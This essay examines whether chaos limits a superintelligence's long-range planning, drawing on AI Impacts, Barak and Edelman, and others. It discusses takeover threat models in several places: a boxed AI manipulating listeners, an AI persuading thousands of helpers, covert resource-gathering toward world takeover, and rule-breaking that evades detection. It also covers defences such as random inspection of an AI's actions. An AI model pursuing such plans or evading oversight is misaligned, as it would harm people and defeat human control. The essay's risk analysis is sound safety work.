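Some writers on AI risk expect a future AI system to defeat humanity by planning further ahead than people can follow. Others think chaos rules this out, because no planner can foresee the results of a long enough plan. Heninger and Johnson ask whether chaos limits a superintelligence, which they define as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or unlimited memory and computing power, that still obeys the laws of physics.

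### Few results to learn from

An AI system would first have to become good at long-range planning, but long plans give it little feedback to learn from. Barak and Edelman argue that current training methods suit short-term goals, because developers can grade the results. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models in programming and mathematics, which fits the argument because a computer can check the answers.

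Barak and Edelman expect the training signal to shrink, possibly exponentially, as goals take longer to reach. Suppose a system is rewarded only after a fixed number of actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system reaches the reward in 37% of attempts if it needs 100 actions, but in only one attempt in about 23,000 if it needs 1,000. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that with a company.

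In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast the game program AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars. The cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in fields such as economic policy, where learning may require experiments on people.

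Simulated feedback could avoid these delays. If it fails past the predictability horizon, skill at long-range planning may grow more slowly than skill at short tasks. Neither essay states this conclusion, which depends on the evidence about simulators as well as the essays' claims about training.

The exponential loss assumes that no reward arrives before the end, and the loss can be much milder when there are partial results earlier. Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2023) found in a simple digit-recognition task that the number of examples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that slow learning may only reflect how inefficiently today's systems use data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

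That answer works well for driving, where a learner gets many corrections every hour. It is weaker for a twenty-year reform judged once, because no learner can extract more information than the result contains. But an AI system could also study detailed records of thousands of past reforms, which contain far more than a list of successes and failures. Human leaders also see few results, so scarce feedback would probably reduce an AI system's advantage over them without reversing it.

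### Tasks with low ceilings

A planner that had learned all it could would still be unable to predict some things. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) illustrates this with three games. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, so people were clearly well short of the limit in chess. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. Heninger and Johnson say such a task has a "low ceiling".

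AI Impacts applies this to a story about an AI system locked in a box. The system says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, and this starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless because it requires an exact forecast of many people and things that the system can no longer influence.

AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on that story. Heninger and Johnson also accept that a superintelligence could far outperform people at many tasks, and that it might find patterns in chaotic systems that we have missed. Their argument therefore implies a limit on AI systems only if conflicts between AI systems and people are decided by tasks in which even the best possible performance is not far above what people can achieve.

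### What chaos in neurons implies about behaviour

The human brain could be the most important case. Individual neurons, small networks of neurons and sensory neurons can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time of this chaos, the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold, is typically less than a second. It concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within a second.

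This treats the Lyapunov time as the predictability horizon, which is usually longer. By the horizon formula, with a Lyapunov time of half a second, an error that starts at a billionth of the tolerable size takes about ten seconds to reach that size. But a real brain scan would start with much larger errors, so forecasts of exact neural activity might well fail within seconds. AI Impacts also says that detailed weather models do worse than historical averages beyond the atmosphere's Lyapunov time. Garg and colleagues' exponents imply a Lyapunov time of two to three days, but weather forecasts stay useful for about ten days.

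There is evidence that human behaviour is partly predictable. The Americans whom Park and colleagues interviewed mostly repeated their survey answers two weeks later, and in the Dutch contest to predict births, people's stated intentions helped. Both results could hold even if neurons are chaotic. AI Impacts acknowledges this, noting that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, that chaotic activity may have stable statistics, and that people can often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place.

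The one-second claim may therefore be roughly right for the exact timing of neural signals, but it has little support as a claim about what people do. AI Impacts bases it on neurons and brain waves, not on choices. It adds that researchers usually can't distinguish chaos from noise in brain waves, except in cases such as epileptic seizures. Chaos could still affect a person's exact words, or tip a decision between evenly balanced options.

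### Copies of brains

Whole brain emulation means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The designer has to choose a scale below which details average out. If single neurons amplify small disturbances, the simulation has to include their proteins, and if proteins do the same, it has to include their atoms. AI Impacts collects estimates of the computing power required, which are 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a simple model of neurons and their connections and up to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random motion of molecules.

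AI Impacts concludes that if chaos amplifies uncertainty all the way up from atoms, nobody can emulate the future behaviour of a particular brain. This conclusion is sound for forecasting a person, but it does not rule out building a mind that thinks as well as that person. Two weather simulations started from nearly identical conditions soon diverge, yet both keep producing realistic weather. An emulated brain could likewise diverge from the original and still work.

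In the strongest version of the argument, brains may need chaos to do some of what they do, so a conventional computer might be unable to match them. AI Impacts suspects this because chaos is so common in nervous systems, and evolution would probably have removed it if it did not help. But the most obvious benefit of chaos is variety, which a program can get from random numbers.

AI Impacts also mentions the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. This failure is weak evidence about chaos, because the map does not show how strong each connection is, and that gap alone could explain it.

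### Persuasion

If a superintelligence could emulate people, it could test thousands of messages on a copy of someone and send the real person the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this kind of manipulation is impossible if emulation is impossible. Heninger and Johnson say more cautiously that unpredictable behaviour would make it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with persuasion, which they compare to getting a dog to give up a bone.

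A persuader doesn't need an exact copy, though. To choose between two messages, it only has to know which works better on average for similar people, which it can learn by trying both on many people. In a conversation it also sees each reply before deciding what to say next, so it never has to forecast more than a few sentences ahead.

The system may not need any particular person's help either. If it persuades only one person in a hundred, it will find 10,000 helpers in a million conversations. Chaos gives better protection when the system needs a particular guard to open a particular door a month after their last conversation. During that month away from the system, the guard can also change their mind or talk to a colleague.

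Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that people in tests of persuasion are usually asked to do little, such as change an opinion or give a £20 bonus to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says events are already proving them wrong and cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment does not test the prediction. The essay also points to suicides linked to chatbots. Those deaths show how much harm conversations with AI systems may do, but not that the systems manipulate people better than trained humans do, so the prediction remains largely untested.

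### Intelligence and long-range jobs

Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that, far enough ahead, a simple rule of thumb forecasts as well as the most sophisticated model, so extra intelligence should help leaders less than it helps engineers. As evidence, they use Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched with the men's later occupations.

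| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the general average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
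| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Politicians and chief executives, who plan furthest ahead, scored lower than the professionals, although the chief executives of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

No occupation in the table comes close to that standard. Doctors average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and Barak and Edelman count medicine among the jobs that reward intelligence. Chief executives of larger firms, who presumably have to plan for more people and longer periods, scored higher than those of smaller firms, which also counts against the argument. AI Impacts offers the alternative explanation that leaders score lower than professionals because firms and voters trade some intelligence for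 other qualities, such as charisma.

Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence about superintelligence, because the scores cover only the narrow range of human ability. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic systems, but points out that good rules of thumb are hard to discover. It expects the advantage of a superintelligence to be smaller than many people assume, but well above zero.

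### How much better forecasts could get

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of elections and other geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools.

AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Forecasters kept improving after Tetlock identified the first superforecasters, as websites such as Metaculus got better at combining many people's predictions. Anyone who had placed the limit at the best performance of 1980 or 2010 would have been wrong. AI Futures Project also notes that evolution never selected people for estimating probabilities accurately, though it concedes that forecasting is a good example of a field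 with little room for improvement.

AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by the summer of 2026. This doesn't settle whether chaos limits what a superintelligent planner can do, because AI systems would have matched humans at some point whether they were approaching a ceiling or about to improve well past the human level.

A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues is evidence that skill can improve forecasts only a little. It found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football games and 6% less for films' box-office earnings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, for example with salary caps. In football, the prediction markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. On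 Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. Part of this larger gap comes from questions with obvious answers, so it overstates how much skill has added.

Alexander then uses three analogies to guess how good the best possible forecaster could be. The first assumes that AI will improve on today's best forecasting as much as prediction markets improved on simple models. The second assumes that it will improve on it as much as the best human team improved on ordinary superforecasters. The third assumes that AI's lead will resemble the one computers now have in chess. For an event that is going to happen but a good prediction market puts at 50%, the best forecaster would on average say 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. These figures rest on rough conversions between scoring systems, and they describe markets on current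 events rather than twenty-year plans.

Reeves still expects AI forecasting to reach a ceiling near the human level, but he does not find this reassuring. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he predicts that AI will become "wildly superhuman at most things" other than forecasting. He compares taking comfort in that exception to dismissing superintelligence because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game decided entirely by luck.

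### Plans that do not need a long forecast

If chaos prevented effective planning, people could not plan effectively either. They live with the same weather, markets and neighbours, yet they have built cities and travelled to the Moon by finding the predictable parts of the world and relying on those. Critics of the chaos argument see no reason to assume that people have left very little predictable structure undiscovered, and the mathematics of chaos does not determine how much remains.

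Skilled pinball players can work around the short prediction horizon, so it does not limit their score. Heninger, who calculated the limit of 12 bounces, notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They keep it away from the round disks, where its path is chaotic.

A capable AI system could choose its plans in the same way. Barak and Edelman write that a plan to take over the world might include setting up companies to earn money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. The plan might take years, but few of its steps require forecasting that far ahead. Money and computing power are useful in almost any future, so the system can collect them without knowing which future will occur. If a company fails or a candidate loses, the system can revise the plan.

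Some steps, such as an open attack, cannot be revised. Even then, the system could wait for favourable conditions and forecast only the few hours or days the attack would take. ISEE-3's controllers had to aim years ahead, but they had unusually accurate equations for the spacecraft's motion.

Long forecasts are unavoidable when a plan takes effect once and the planner then loses contact with it, as in the story of the boxed AI system. They also matter when useful results arrive too late for corrections. A system that tried to shape the politics of the 2060s by changing what schools teach today would have almost as much trouble as a human planner, unless the effect on average opinion was predictable.

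A controller has to keep observing and acting, so it depends on access that people can notice and cut off. Chaos therefore rules out the plan that would be hardest to detect, a single harmless-looking remark meant to have enormous consequences years later. It also makes the controller's influence fade when contact ends, unless the controller has changed something lasting, such as a law or the ownership of a company.

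### Small advantages and single failures

A system that can't predict far ahead might still win through a small advantage in many short contests. Suppose it has a 54% chance of winning each contest against human opponents, and the contests are independent and equally important. It then has a 79% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a more than 99% chance of winning most of 1,001. Business competition is partly like this, since a trading firm that loses today can trade again tomorrow.

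The result is very different if one failure ends the attempt. A system that escapes notice 99% of the time when it breaks a rule has only a 5% chance of breaking rules 300 times without being caught. Repetition favours the attacker if the defenders are the ones who must succeed every time. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts.

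The size of the advantage therefore matters less than the consequences of a loss for each side. A tight limit on forecasting would keep the advantage small in each contest that depends on forecasts, but it would not stop the system from entering many of them. AI systems can also have advantages that do not depend on forecasts, such as working faster and running many copies.

### Defenders face the same limits

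Chaos also limits what human defenders can predict. They cannot simulate the next twenty years to find out which safety policy will work, or foresee everything an AI system will do once millions of people are using it. If neither side can predict events past the predictability horizon, an AI system should have only a small advantage in long-range forecasting, but both sides will depend more on how quickly they notice and react to events.

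Barak and Edelman compare a long-term AI system with people assisted by short-term AI systems, rather than with people alone. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. They doubt that the AI-run firm would have an overwhelming advantage, because its superior long-range strategy would help little in an unpredictable world.

Unpredictability could also favour the AI-run firm. As in the earlier replanning example, a system strays much further from its target when its controller corrects it less often. If the human chief executive needs three days to approve what the AI-run firm decides in one, the human-led firm will recover more slowly from every surprise. It could delegate more decisions to its AI systems, but the human would then control less of the firm.

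Defenders can rely on checks that need no long forecast. Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI systems to prove that important software has no security flaws, and to monitor other AI systems. They add that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. This helps more with code or a mathematical proof than with a long-range strategy that can only be judged by its eventual results. But chaos gives people a good reason to refuse such a strategy if its benefits depend on a precise chain of events far past the predictability horizon, because the AI system proposing it cannot know that it will work either.

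Randomness can help defenders as well. Suppose they inspect a tenth of an AI system's actions, chosen by a physical random process that no intelligence can predict. If the system takes 50 harmful actions, the chance that none of them is inspected is about 0.5%. The inspectors still have to recognise a harmful action, which may be difficult if its worst effects come years later.
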